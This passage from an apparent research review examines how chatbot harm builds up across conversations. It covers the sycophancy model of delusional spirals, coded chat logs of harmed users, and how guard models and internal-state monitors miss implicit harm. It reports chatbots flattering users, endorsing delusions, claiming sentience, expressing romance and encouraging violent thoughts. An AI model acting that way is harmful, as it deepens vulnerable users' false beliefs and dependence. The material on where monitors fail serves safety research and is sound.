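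A phrase's meaning can depend on its audience. "Wonder-working power" has a second meaning for only some listeners, so a detector has to account for who will read a phrase as well as its wording. In a private conversation with a chatbot, the audience is a single user, and the relevant facts about that person may be in earlier messages or missing from the record.

Harm can also depend on background knowledge. The robbers' remarks are a threat only to someone who knows they are robbers. In *ShieldVLM*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 2,100 pairs of texts and images in which each half looks harmless but the combination doesn't. They explain that such harm can depend on cultural knowledge. For example, taking chrysanthemums to a wedding is deeply offensive in cultures that associate the flowers with mourning, but a description of the bouquet wouldn't reveal this.

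The third is what the writer could have said but didn't. The reference letter is damaging only when compared with the letter a good philosophy student would have received. A detector has to compare the newsletter with other true sentences about the same month, such as "The money troubles began when the roof needed replacing," to detect that it has framed Daniel. Checking each statement for accuracy doesn't help, because the problem is which statements the writer chose.

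A large language model has a clear advantage here because its training has given it knowledge of robbers, chrysanthemums and job references, and it can generate alternative versions of a sentence for comparison. Testing is needed to show whether it applies this knowledge to an ordinary-looking message.

### Do language models catch the hint?

Language models often understand indirect comments, but less reliably than people do. In *You Really Didn't Get That?*, Hong, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on indirect and playful comments from Chinese social media. The models had to distinguish between plausible readings of what a comment was doing in its exchange. They averaged 68.7%, compared with 90.8% for people. They often noticed that a comment was ironic or playful but misjudged how the irony worked or what the writer was doing with it. A moderator needs to judge this correctly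 because friendly teasing and mockery can both be ironic.

Difficulty also depends on the type of hint. In *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025), three of the small open models tested with a simple prompt scored between 78% and 80% on indirect speech, such as a request phrased as a remark, but only 40% to 55% on irony. Adding an explanation of Grice's theory to the prompt raised their irony scores from 55% to 73%, from 47% to 70% and from 40% to 55%. It helped less with remarks that break a conversational maxim, where one model improved from 56% to 68% and the other two got slightly worse. Irony is Grice's own example of a broken maxim, so the theory seems to help with familiar patterns more than with the general skill of interpreting broken maxims.

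Guidance also helps larger, newer models, though modestly. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) asked models to find coded language in 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky, and included in the prompt a detailed scheme of the ways people disguise meaning. Their scheme raised accuracy over the best existing one by 3.8 percentage points for GPT-5.4, 2.1 for DeepSeek V4 and 0.9 for Sonnet 4.6.

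Recognising a known dog whistle is easier than discovering a new one. Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues (2025), in *Making FETCH! Happen*, point out that experts' lists of dog whistles are hard to keep up to date. They tested whether existing systems could find unfamiliar dog whistles in three large collections of social media posts, and none got meaningful results. Their own system, which combines a language model with a search for similar posts, did better.

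Understanding a dog whistle is also different from responding to it safely. In *Can LLMs Hear the Dogwhistle?*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 prompt templates, such as a request to join an online discussion of a given term. They filled the templates with dog whistles to make 11,150 prompts and with openly offensive terms to make another 5,900. On average, ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave harmful replies to 16.7% of the dog whistle prompts and 3.8% of the prompts with openly offensive terms.

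The two figures behind that fourfold gap were measured differently, so the gap isn't strong evidence that models miss coded meaning. For dog whistle prompts, the LLM judge counted a reply as harmful even if it was pleasant on the surface and harmful only under the coded meaning. For offensive prompts, it counted only explicit harm. Most of the harmful replies to dog whistles were implicitly harmful, so a common scale might have produced a much smaller gap, or none. A harmful reply also doesn't show whether the model missed the coded meaning or detected it and responded in line with it. Liu and colleagues raise the second possibility because the larger Llama model did slightly worse than the smaller one (19.8% against 16.8%).

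Models gave harmful replies to 21.3% of the dog whistle prompts that favoured the term and to 13.5% of those that opposed it, with both groups scored the same way. So the risk from a coded phrase depends partly on the sentence around it, which a list of dog whistles doesn't cover.

### Is inferred meaning too subjective to moderate?

If the harm of an insinuation lies in what readers infer, and readers infer different things, a moderator who removes it may be punishing someone for an inference that only the moderator made. This is a serious objection, and people do disagree about implicit hate. For the Implicit Hate Corpus, one of the datasets in the Twitch audit, ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021) had three people sort each tweet as explicit hate, implicit hate or neither. At least two of the three agreed on 95.3% of the tweets, but all three agreed on only 45.6%. The lower figure is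 more informative because, with only three options, at least two of three people will often agree by chance.

How much people disagree depends on the question. In *Social Bias Frames*, Sap, Gabriel and colleagues (2020) asked people several questions about each social media post and measured how often two people gave the same answer. They also reported Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by chance. An alpha of 0 means agreement is at chance level, and 1 means it is perfect.

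| Question about the post | Pairs agreeing | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Is it lewd? | 94% | 0.62 |
| Is it offensive? | 76% | 0.51 |
| Did the writer intend to offend? | 75% | 0.46 |
| Does it imply something about a group? | 74% | 0.48 |

People agreed about implications almost as often as about offensiveness, which platforms already moderate. Rejecting the moderation of implied meaning because of these figures would therefore mean rejecting much of ordinary moderation too. Alpha was lowest for the writer's intention, which is another reason to prefer Camp's test of how a reasonable hearer would understand the words.

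Language models tend to answer broad questions more reliably than fine ones. *The Surge of Anti-Semitism in German Social Media* (2026) found that they could reliably judge whether a post was antisemitic when they had careful instructions and experts had labelled the test data. Their results for specific categories of antisemitism were uneven, and they systematically confused neighbouring labels. An operator can therefore be reasonably confident that a post is antisemitic but unsure of its category.

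In a successful insinuation, as Camp describes it, everyone involved knows what the speaker meant, and the later argument about interpretation is partly a pretence. Dog whistles cause real disagreement about meaning, as the speaker intends. If two out of three annotators don't know the code, a majority vote will label the message harmless, and a classifier trained on that label will learn to let it through.

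## How does harm build up when every message looks acceptable?

A chatbot keeps telling a man to trust his instincts, and he comes to believe that his sister is plotting against him, although none of the messages he receives looks harmful.

### The condition, stated formally

Suppose a message-level classifier gives each message a harm score between 0 and 1, and a filter blocks any message that scores 0.5 or more. Call the scores of the *n* messages in a conversation s₁, s₂, … sₙ. Cumulative harm gets past the filter when two things are true at once:

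1. Every message scores below the threshold, so max(s₁, … sₙ) < 0.5.
2. The conversation as a whole does harm.

The classifier may have worked correctly, because another user might get exactly the same reply while choosing a birthday present for his sister. A classifier that reads only the reply has to give both cases the same score, wherever the operator sets the threshold. Reading the user's message too helps only a little, since "She stopped talking when I came in" is also an ordinary thing to say.

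### Why a lower threshold doesn't help

If the reply scores 0.15, a threshold of 0.1 would block it for the suspicious brother, but also for the one buying a present. Longer harmless conversations are also more likely to cause a false alarm, because one wrongly flagged message is enough. If a filter wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless messages, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* harmless messages is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

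| Length of harmless conversation | Filter wrongly flags 1% of messages | Filter wrongly flags 0.1% of messages |
|---|---|---|
| 14 messages | 13% | 1.4% |
| 100 messages | 63% | 10% |
| 300 messages | 95% | 26% |

False flags tend to cluster in certain conversations, so the true figures would be somewhat lower. But a threshold low enough to catch bland encouragement would wrongly flag far more than 1% of messages, and therefore nearly every long conversation. An operator could wait for several flags before acting, but that requires counting flags across the conversation instead of filtering each message on its own.

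### A model of a conversation that goes wrong

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of one way a series of acceptable replies could lead a sensible person to a false belief. The simulated user follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence. She faces a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe (the true answer in this example) or dangerous.

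Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, which she draws at random according to her current belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so with a probability of 70%.
2. The bot privately looks up two facts, such as the day's headlines. Each fact has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the true answer and a 2/5 chance of pointing to the false one. If vaccines were dangerous, these chances would be the other way round.
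3. The bot chooses what to report. An impartial bot picks one of the two facts at random. A sycophantic bot picks whatever best supports the opinion the user has just stated.
4. The user revises her belief, and the next round begins.

The bot only supports whatever she said last, so any lasting false belief is an unintended by-product.

The user starts out 50% sure of the false answer, and the conversation lasts 100 rounds. Chandra and colleagues varied the share of rounds in which the bot is sycophantic (π) from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and ran 10,000 conversations at each setting. They counted a catastrophic spiral whenever the user became at least 99% sure of the false answer. That level represents the point at which someone might act on the belief, for instance by cancelling a vaccination.

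### Why true facts are enough

Each fact the user hears is alarming with probability 3/5 if vaccines are dangerous and 2/5 if they are safe. An alarming fact multiplies her odds on "dangerous" by (3/5) ÷ (2/5), or 1.5, and a reassuring one divides them by 1.5. She starts at odds of 1 to 1, so she needs twelve more alarming facts than reassuring ones to pass 99% confidence, which is odds of 99 to 1. Eleven bring her to about 86 to 1, and twelve to about 130 to 1.

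Suppose a user states the false view in every round, and a sycophantic bot may report only true facts. The bot can confirm her view unless both facts are reassuring, which happens in 3/5 × 3/5 = 36% of rounds, so it can confirm her view in the other 64%. An impartial bot confirms it in 40%.

| Bot | Confirms the false view | Contradicts it | Average net movement per round | Typical time to 99% certainty |
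|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 40% | 60% | 0.20 facts towards the truth | 60 rounds, sure of the truth |
| Sycophantic, true facts only | 64% | 36% | 0.28 facts towards the false belief | 43 rounds, sure of the false belief |
| Sycophantic, may invent facts | 100% | 0% | 1 fact towards the false belief | 12 rounds, sure of the false belief |

The selective bot in the middle row reports only true things, and the impartial bot could have reported any of them. Even a perfect filter for false claims would therefore have nothing to block. The two bots differ only in how often they confirm the user's view, and the difference takes many rounds to become clear. In ten rounds, the selective bot confirms it about six times and the impartial bot four, a gap that could easily be luck. In fifty rounds, the counts are 32 and 20, a gap that would rarely occur by chance.

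In the full model the user is less stubborn and sometimes states the true view. A selective bot then supports the truth, which it can do in 84% of rounds. Whether the bot pulls her towards the truth or away from it depends on how often she states each view, and so on what she already believes. If the bot is always selective, the average round moves her towards the truth when she is less than about 71% confident in the false answer, and away from it when she is more confident than that. If she starts at 50%, three alarming facts in a row are enough to take her past that tipping point.

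This explains why some users in the simulated conversations quickly learn the truth while others become nearly certain of the opposite. Under the model's settings, about 15% of users would become falsely certain when talking to a bot that is always selective and always truthful, compared with less than 1% for an impartial bot.

### Do truthful bots and warned users fix it?

Chandra and colleagues simulated two possible remedies, alone and together. One restricts the bot to true facts. The other warns the user that the bot may be sycophantic, and the user then estimates from its replies how often it is. A naive user assumes that the bot is impartial. The table shows how often catastrophic spirals occurred, compared with an entirely impartial bot.

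| | Naive user | Informed user |
|---|---|---|
| Bot may invent facts | Clearly more often from π = 0.1, rising to 50% of conversations at π = 1 | Clearly more often between π = 0.1 and 0.5, then declining |
| Bot reports only true facts | Less often than with invented facts, but still clearly above the impartial bot from π = 0.1 | Clearly more often from π = 0.2, and rising with π |

The figure is 50% because a bot that always invents support gives the user no information about the world. She ends up certain of whichever answer she happened to favour early on, and that answer is false half the time.

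Inventing facts does some harm even without sycophancy. Chandra and colleagues also simulated a bot that made up facts at random, regardless of what the user had said. This bot caused spirals in naive users too, but at every setting above zero it caused fewer than the sycophantic bot did.

Warning the user helped a great deal. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the charts for naive users run to 60%, while those for informed users stop at 1.5%. An informed user also notices very frequent sycophancy more easily, so spirals become rarer at high rates of sycophancy when the bot invents facts. When the bot reports only true facts, she has more trouble telling that it is selecting them, and the truthful bot was more dangerous for her than the one that invents facts. Chandra and colleagues compare this to Bayesian persuasion, a result in economics in which a prosecutor can raise a judge's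 conviction rate by choosing what to investigate and present, even though the judge knows the prosecutor's strategy.

### What the model leaves out

The model shows that a spiral is possible. The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* notes that the model reduces complicated beliefs to a yes-or-no question and that how often spirals occur in the real world remains unknown.

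Chandra and colleagues treat their simulated user, an ideal reasoner, as an upper limit on how well people could resist. Her reasoning probably does make her harder to mislead, but other assumptions make her more vulnerable than most people. All her evidence comes from the bot, with none from friends, newspapers or a doctor. She also starts out giving the false view a 50% chance, whereas few people are evenly divided on whether a relative is plotting against them. Somebody who began 99% sure of the truth would need 23 net confirmations of the false view rather than 12, and would rarely state that view for the bot to confirm. Chandra and colleagues found that a stronger initial belief in the truth made spirals rarer overall, though the pattern across the four conditions stayed the same.

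Experiments with people have produced mixed evidence. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) derived a similar result mathematically and found support for it in a number puzzle with 557 participants. However, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports that advice from a measurably sycophantic model still made people more accurate on average. Neither experiment involved weeks of intimate conversation about one idea.

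Another criticism is that the model is too narrow. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) accepts that reinforcement of beliefs is a real danger but argues that some users undergo a deeper change, which it calls "existential drift". The model includes only a single belief, so it can't represent that change. It also leaves out affection, praise and lost sleep, and its bot only reports facts.

### What 19 sets of chat logs contain

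Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, examined real conversations that had gone wrong. Between September 2025 and January 2026, they ran a survey for people whom chatbots had harmed psychologically and invited them to upload their logs. They advertised it publicly, by word of mouth and on a private social media site. More logs came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit that supports people emotionally harmed by AI, and journalists referred some participants. The researchers excluded logs that were not in English, were hard to process or showed no sign of delusions.

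That left 19 people, 4,761 conversations and 391,562 messages. Where the chatbot model was known, it was usually GPT-4o. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, far short of the 43 rounds in the calculation above. But every participant had at least one conversation of 125 messages or more, and the longest conversation had 5,067.

Many conversations began with an ordinary task. One participant asked for career advice and later started planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Another discussed physics, came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future, and decided to notify space agencies. One participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

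To describe what happened during the conversations, the researchers defined 28 codes for things a message might do, each with examples. They started with 53, drawn from the logs and from psychiatric descriptions of delusions, and revised them over several rounds. The final codes cover sycophancy, delusional content, the relationship between user and chatbot, mental health, and self-harm or violence. Some apply to the user's messages and others to the chatbot's.

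Reading all the messages 28 times by hand was impractical, so a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, coded them. It read each message with the three before it and scored how well each relevant code applied, from 0 to 10. Most codes needed a score of at least 7 to count as a match, and the rest, including those about self-harm and violence, needed at least 9.

By this measure, the chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages. (The paper's introduction gives more than 80%, but its chart and the researchers' summary show the lower figure.) Most of this was mild. The most common code was praise or encouragement, such as "You're on the right track", which appeared in 65% of chatbot messages. The chatbots claimed or implied that they were conscious or had feelings in 21.2% of their messages, and this happened in all but one person's logs. Users endorsed a delusion in 15.5% of their messages.

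The logs also contain messages that a filter should catch individually. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. But such messages were rare. The language model marked 134,628 chatbot messages as praise or encouragement and only 285 as helping with self-harm or violence. Blocking all 285 would have been worthwhile, but it would have left nearly all the flattery in place.

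### Did flattery and romance keep people talking?

Moore and colleagues also measured how much longer conversations lasted after each kind of message. They compared messages of that kind with other messages at the same relative point in a conversation, such as halfway through. After a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. After a chatbot message claiming sentience, it was more than 50% longer.

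This fits the idea that such messages keep people talking, but other explanations fit too. People who are already attached to a chatbot probably talk longer and receive more declarations of love. The comparison also can't show whether a message prolongs conversations or is just more common in long ones.

Romance and claims of sentience tended to occur together. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience.

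### How far can the labels be trusted?

All these rates depend on the language model's coding. To check it, the researchers took 20 messages for each code, 560 in total. Ten were messages the model had marked as matches, and ten were chosen at random. Three of the researchers judged each message without seeing the model's answer.

The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which, like the alpha used for *Social Bias Frames*, is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The model's kappa with the human majority was .566, and the humans' kappa with one another was .613. They used different versions of kappa for the two figures, so the comparison is approximate, but the model seems to have agreed with people nearly as well as people agreed with one another.

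Most of the model's mistakes were false positives, however. It caught 183 of the 191 messages that the human majority counted as matches (96% recall), but it also flagged 116 of the 369 others (a 31% false positive rate). Because the researchers had deliberately included many flagged messages, the randomly chosen half of the sample better represents the logs as a whole. In that half, the model found 49 matches and people found 25, so some of the published rates are probably too high.

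Reliability also varied between codes. The rates below are averages across participants, and kappa compares the model with the human majority.

| What the chatbot's message does | Share of chatbot messages | Matches that people confirmed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praises or encourages the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 | .50 |
| Gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 | .24 |
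| Restates what the user said | 36.3% | 3 of 9 | .36 |
| Endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 | .49 |
| Claims or implies sentience | 21.2% | 13 of 14 | .89 |
| Expresses romantic interest | 9.1% | 11 of 12 | .90 |

These checks are rough because they used only 20 messages per code. The figure for sentience still looks fairly solid, but the one for grand significance doesn't, since even people barely agreed on that code (kappa of .17). Moore and colleagues recommend using their tool only for broad statistics or to select messages for people to review.

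### What the logs can't establish

The study's larger problem is that it has no comparison group, and better labels wouldn't solve that. All 19 participants came forward, or had their logs submitted, because something had gone wrong, and the researchers then excluded logs without delusions. Nobody coded the logs of similar people who used the same chatbots heavily and came to no harm. Their chatbots may have praised them in 65% of messages too. The study also counts restating what somebody has said as sycophancy, though it is a normal way to show that you are listening. The study therefore can't show whether sycophancy caused the delusions, how common such cases are, or whether a detector using these codes could tell a harmful conversation from a harmless one. Moore and colleagues say that the codes describe their participants and shouldn't be used to classify conversations as delusional.

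The sample is also less varied than its size might suggest, because two people supplied nearly half of the 391,562 messages. The researchers had few diagnoses or medical outcomes to compare with the logs.

### Who keeps a delusion going?

The order of messages gives some evidence about who influences whom, even without a comparison group. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) fits a statistical model to logs from 19 people in much the same collection. In the model, each delusional message raises the odds that later messages will be delusional too. This effect fades with time, but if another delusional message arrives before it is gone, the two effects add up. The half-life in the table is the number of turns the affected speaker takes before the effect of one message halves.

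| Influence | Half-life | Typical effect on the odds of a delusional message |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 2.5 turns | × 3.0 |
| User on their own later messages | 2.4 turns | × 1.5 |
| Chatbot on user | 0.8 turns | × 1.5 |
| User on chatbot | 0.5 turns | × 1.3 |

A version of the model without any chatbot influence on the user fitted the logs significantly worse, which counts against the view that chatbots merely echo delusions that would have developed anyway. Users had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, but that effect faded quickly. The chatbot's consistency with its own earlier messages contributed most to sustaining delusional talk.

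Chandra and colleagues' bot chooses each reply afresh, so it has no tendency to repeat earlier claims. But if Mehta and colleagues are right, a real chatbot that has called a user's theory a breakthrough is more likely to do so again, partly because its earlier answer is still in the conversation. A filter that removed only the worst reply would leave the others to influence the next one.

This evidence is correlational. The order of two messages doesn't prove that the first caused the second, and something outside the conversation, such as a worsening illness, could affect both. An experiment would settle the question, but it would be unethical because it would deliberately expose people to a chatbot that encourages delusions.

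Researchers can safely experiment on the chatbot's side of the conversation, though. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) gave newer models 589 stretches of conversation from 18 of the participants and coded the replies. Every model still showed some of the harmful behaviours, though usually less than the original chatbots had. The delusional codes applied to 15.6% of GPT-5.4's replies, compared with 86.2% of the originals. Some of that drop occurred because the researchers had picked passages where the original chatbot behaved badly. When they ran GPT-4o itself again, it scored only 50.3%.

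One study varied how much of the earlier conversation a model could see. With up to 20 messages of context, the model failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of its replies to users who had expressed suicidal thoughts. Adding 350 earlier messages before the same passages raised the failure rate to 41.1%. A safety test that uses only short conversations would miss that increase.

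## How well do classifiers judge a single message?

Some implicit harm is visible in a single reply, such as the hint about Daniel and the club accounts or the companion chatbot's promise to "just wait here" while its user sleeps. Whether message-level classifiers catch it depends on how developers build them.

### How a guard model reaches a verdict

A guard model is a language model trained to judge whether text is safe. Google's ShieldGemma-9B is a typical example. It began as a general-purpose model with about nine billion parameters, and Google trained it further on texts labelled for harm. To check a reply, an operator supplies the user's prompt, the reply and a written guideline for one category of harm. The model returns the probability that the reply breaks the guideline.

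*AERIC* (2026), which compares several guards, ran ShieldGemma with guidelines for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit information, and used the highest of the four probabilities as the score. Suppose the bedtime reply gets probabilities of 0.02 for dangerous content, 0.05 for harassment, 0.01 for hate speech and 0.03 for sexual content. Its score is 0.05, so a filter with a threshold of 0.5 lets it through.

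WildGuard, a guard from the Allen Institute for AI, classifies a finished reply as harmful or harmless. Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B, from Alibaba, updates its verdict with every token (a word or piece of a word), so it can interrupt a reply before the user has seen all of it.

### Why guards miss implicit harm

Sometimes a guard misses harm because nobody has defined a category for it. The bedtime reply isn't dangerous, harassing, hateful or sexual in the usual sense, so a low score under those four guidelines is correct. Training the guard on more examples of the same four categories wouldn't change that.

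A guard can also miss harm that falls into one of its categories, because its training examples were mostly explicit. An operator could reasonably count the hint about Daniel as harassment. But if nearly all the harassment in the training data consists of threats and insults, the guard will mainly learn to recognise those. Fixing this requires training examples of innuendo, whereas catching the bedtime reply requires a new guideline.

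Hate speech helps separate the two causes, because guards commonly have a category for it. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, 2026) cites research by Zeng and colleagues in which ShieldGemma and Meta's LlamaGuard often classed hateful metaphors as harmless. A missing category can't explain those errors. However, Zeng and colleagues used special techniques to make models produce disguised hate, so everyday examples may be easier to catch.

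Surana and colleagues also point out that most safety evaluations focus on slurs, threats and profanity. A guard can do well on such tests without recognising anything subtler.

Their experiment shows how this weakness can distort safety measurements. They steered GPT-2, a small, old language model, away from toxic language and had it continue opening phrases from ordinary web text and from ToxiGen, a collection of implicit hate. Perspective, the Jigsaw tool that did poorly on negated hate in *HateCheck*, rated all of the web text continuations as safe and 98.5% of the ToxiGen ones. ToxiGen avoids slurs by design and relies on claims such as that a minority is poor because it doesn't value education. If GPT-2 continued in the same style, Perspective may have missed much of the harm, and the true safety rate would be lower.

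### How three guards did on implicit harm

*AERIC* tested the guards on two collections of implicit harm. DiaSafety has 1,094 test rows, in which the safety of a reply often depends on the message it answers. Harmful Advice has 550 rows, and the harmful ones can sound reasonable when each sentence is read alone. The table gives each detector's AUROC, with the 95% confidence interval in brackets. The table's last two rows are for a new kind of monitor that takes its input from inside the chatbot's own model.

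| Detector | Input | DiaSafety | Harmful Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma-9B | Finished reply | 0.49 (0.46–0.52) | 0.37 (0.32–0.43) |
| WildGuard | Finished reply | 0.69 (0.66–0.71) | 0.68 (0.66–0.70) |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B | Reply, token by token | 0.68 (0.65–0.71) | 0.82 (0.78–0.86) |
| New monitor in Qwen3-8B | Model's internal states | 0.71 (0.68–0.74) | 0.86 (0.82–0.89) |
| New monitor in Gemma-4-E4B | Model's internal states | 0.72 (0.69–0.75) | 0.83 (0.79–0.87) |

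ShieldGemma did no better than guessing on DiaSafety. On Harmful Advice it did worse than guessing, because it usually gave harmless advice a higher harm score than harmful advice. This may be because good advice often mentions the danger it warns against, while bad advice sounds calm. Bad advice about a marriage or a pension also fits none of the four guidelines, so the result doesn't show how ShieldGemma would do with a guideline written for bad advice.

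*AERIC* converted WildGuard's output into yes-or-no decisions. If it calculated WildGuard's AUROC of 0.69 from those decisions, recall was about 37 percentage points higher than the false positive rate, because AUROC then equals (1 + recall − false positive rate) ÷ 2. WildGuard might, for example, have caught 50% of the harmful replies while flagging 13% of the harmless ones, or caught 80% while flagging 43%. Yes-or-no decisions also put WildGuard at a disadvantage, because they give every flagged reply the same score.

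The new monitor's lead on DiaSafety is small, and its confidence intervals overlap with those of WildGuard and Qwen3Guard. On a measure that summarises precision across all thresholds, Qwen3Guard scored slightly higher than the Qwen version of the monitor (0.641 against 0.634). Even with the best DiaSafety result, 0.72, a random harmless reply gets a higher harm score than a random harmful one about 28% of the time.

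### Monitoring the model as it writes

As a language model writes, it computes a hidden state at every token. This is a long list of numbers that represents the text so far and helps determine what comes next. It may contain signs of where a reply is heading before the harmful words appear. The monitor in *AERIC* compresses each hidden state to 128 numbers and calculates three scores from them:

- **Hazard** estimates whether harmful text is about to begin, within the next 16 tokens. The training data marks where the harm starts in each harmful reply.
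- **Support** estimates whether the reply is safe help, such as calming somebody down or setting a limit. The training data contrasts safe replies, including harmless answers to harmful prompts, with replies that are harmful or about to become so.
- **Residual** estimates whether the reply is moving away from the prompt in a harmful direction. The training data pairs safe and unsafe replies to the same prompts, so the prompt's subject can't explain the difference between them.

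The combined score is hazard − α × support + β × residual, where the developers choose the weights α and β using separate test data.

The monitor smooths the scores so that one odd token doesn't raise a flag. At each token, the new average is 0.3 times the current score plus 0.7 times the previous average. Suppose the average is 0.2, the threshold is 0.7, and the next three tokens each score 1.0. The average rises to 0.44, then 0.61, then 0.73, so the monitor raises a flag at the third token. If the scores had dropped back to 0.2 after the first token, the average would have fallen from 0.44 without reaching the threshold.

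The support score made the largest difference on Harmful Advice. With the hazard score alone, AUROC was 0.69. Adding the support score raised it to 0.84, and then adding the residual score raised it to 0.86. On DiaSafety, the same additions raised AUROC from 0.68 to 0.70 and then to 0.71.

Scoring support matters because helpful replies can resemble harmful ones. "Put the pills down and call your brother now" is urgent, emotional and about an overdose, yet it may be the best thing a chatbot could say. A monitor that scores only hazard is likely to flag such replies, and interrupting them could leave a distressed user without help. A support score can count against blocking a reply, which no blocklist entry can do.

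The results also suggest that explicit examples teach a detector something useful about implicit harm, at least when it has access to the model's internal states. The hazard score was learned from explicitly harmful text, yet by itself it did about as well on DiaSafety as WildGuard. This makes it harder to blame explicit training examples when classifiers miss implicit harm.

The monitor also adds little delay, because it reuses numbers the model has already computed. It slowed replies by 2.3% on average, compared with 79% for Qwen3Guard. ShieldGemma slowed them by 159% and WildGuard by 217% when they rechecked the growing reply every eight tokens. But to use the monitor, an operator needs access to the model's internal states, which companies that rent a model usually don't have.

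In a separate test, *AERIC* set the monitor's threshold so that it would flag at most 10% of harmless replies in a calibration set. The monitor in Qwen3-8B then raised a flag within 64 tokens for 64% of the requests in HarmBench, a set of openly harmful requests, while Qwen3Guard did so for 11%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Qwen3Guard used its standard settings and may raise fewer false alarms.

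### When a judge flags too much

An LLM judge isn't limited to preset categories, since an operator can describe any behaviour in words. But the judge may then flag that behaviour in almost every message. The high recall of the language models that outperformed AutoMod doesn't rule this out, because a judge that called every comment hateful would also catch all the hateful ones.

Few false positive rates are available for LLM judges of implicit hate. Some of the most detailed recent figures come from Moore and colleagues, whose judge looked instead for flattery, delusions and other behaviour in the logs of people whom chatbots had harmed. The judge had a 31% false positive rate on a sample in which half the messages were ones it had already flagged. The other half was chosen at random and better reflects how the judge performs on the logs as a whole.

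| | Full sample | Random half |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 560 | 280 |
| Matches, according to people | 191 | 25 |
| Recall | 96% | 76% |
| False positive rate | 31% | 12% |
| Precision | 61% | 39% |

The false positive rate is much lower in the random half, but so is precision, because real matches are rarer there. About three in five flags in that half were wrong. Recall is higher in the full sample because it includes many messages that the judge itself had selected, and the judge was bound to flag most of the matches among them.

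A stricter threshold doesn't remove the problem. The judge used a stricter one for users' suicidal and violent thoughts, and two researchers then read every message it flagged. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flags for suicidal thoughts (85%) and 82 of the 133 for violent thoughts (62%). The judge had persistent difficulty distinguishing role-play from sincere statements, and Moore and colleagues revised its instructions many times to help.

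Their instructions also required the judge to explain its decision and quote the exact words that supported it, without inferring anything beyond the text. Requiring quoted evidence probably limits false alarms, but it would work poorly for detecting insinuation, where the harm lies in what readers infer.

The false positive rate could be lower than 12% in ordinary chats, which probably contain fewer borderline messages, but the study didn't include any.

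Judging a message without the rest of the conversation can also be an advantage. Luthra (2026), in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, tested how models respond to simulated users with delusional beliefs. In conversation, the models affirmed claims that they correctly criticised when shown them alone. Telling a model to be honest produced some disagreement, but within a few turns it affirmed the claims again. The experiments were small and mostly used one model, Claude Haiku 5.5. If the result holds more widely, a separate judge could catch a bad reply even if the same model wrote the reply.

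### Classifiers for emotional cues

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, used 25 classifiers built to judge the manner of a conversation. Each classifier is a question that a language model answers with "yes", "no" or "unsure", such as whether the chatbot uses a pet name like "honey" or "sweetie". The language model receives some earlier messages as context but judges only the last one, and it is instructed to disregard fiction that the user has asked for.

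The classifiers work in two stages. Five broad ones check the whole conversation for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem issues and possible dependence on the chatbot. If one of these gives a positive result, the system runs the related classifiers from a set of 20 narrower ones. Twelve of the 20 look at the user's messages, six at the chatbot's, and two at an exchange between them. This saves computing, because most conversations contain little emotion. But a clingy reply could go undetected if nothing else in the conversation triggered a broad classifier.

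The definitions are specific enough to cover the bedtime reply. One classifier checks whether the chatbot makes demands on the user, with neediness and clinginess given as examples. Another detects when the chatbot expresses a desire for something. "I want you to keep talking to me" counts, but "I hope you have a great day!" doesn't.

Phang and colleagues checked each classifier against a small internal set of example conversations but don't report error rates. They also compared classifier results with survey answers for about 400 ChatGPT users. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend tended to trigger the broad classifiers more often, along with several narrower ones, such as those for affectionate language and seeking support.

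A randomised trial with 981 participants provides another check. Some participants talked to a voice version of ChatGPT instructed to be captivating and express its feelings openly, and others to one instructed to be formal and composed. The classifiers for chatbot messages flagged messages from the expressive version more often, as they should if they detect emotional behaviour. They flagged messages from the text version even more often, but that version had neither set of instructions, so this result is harder to interpret.

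These checks suggest that the classifiers measure something real across groups of people, but they don't show how often an individual flag is right. A classifier could mislabel many messages and still produce more flags for people who think of ChatGPT as a friend. Phang and colleagues describe their results as descriptive statistics rather than precise accounts of individual interactions. To protect privacy, nobody read the more than three million conversations in their analysis of ordinary ChatGPT use, so nobody could check the flags against them.

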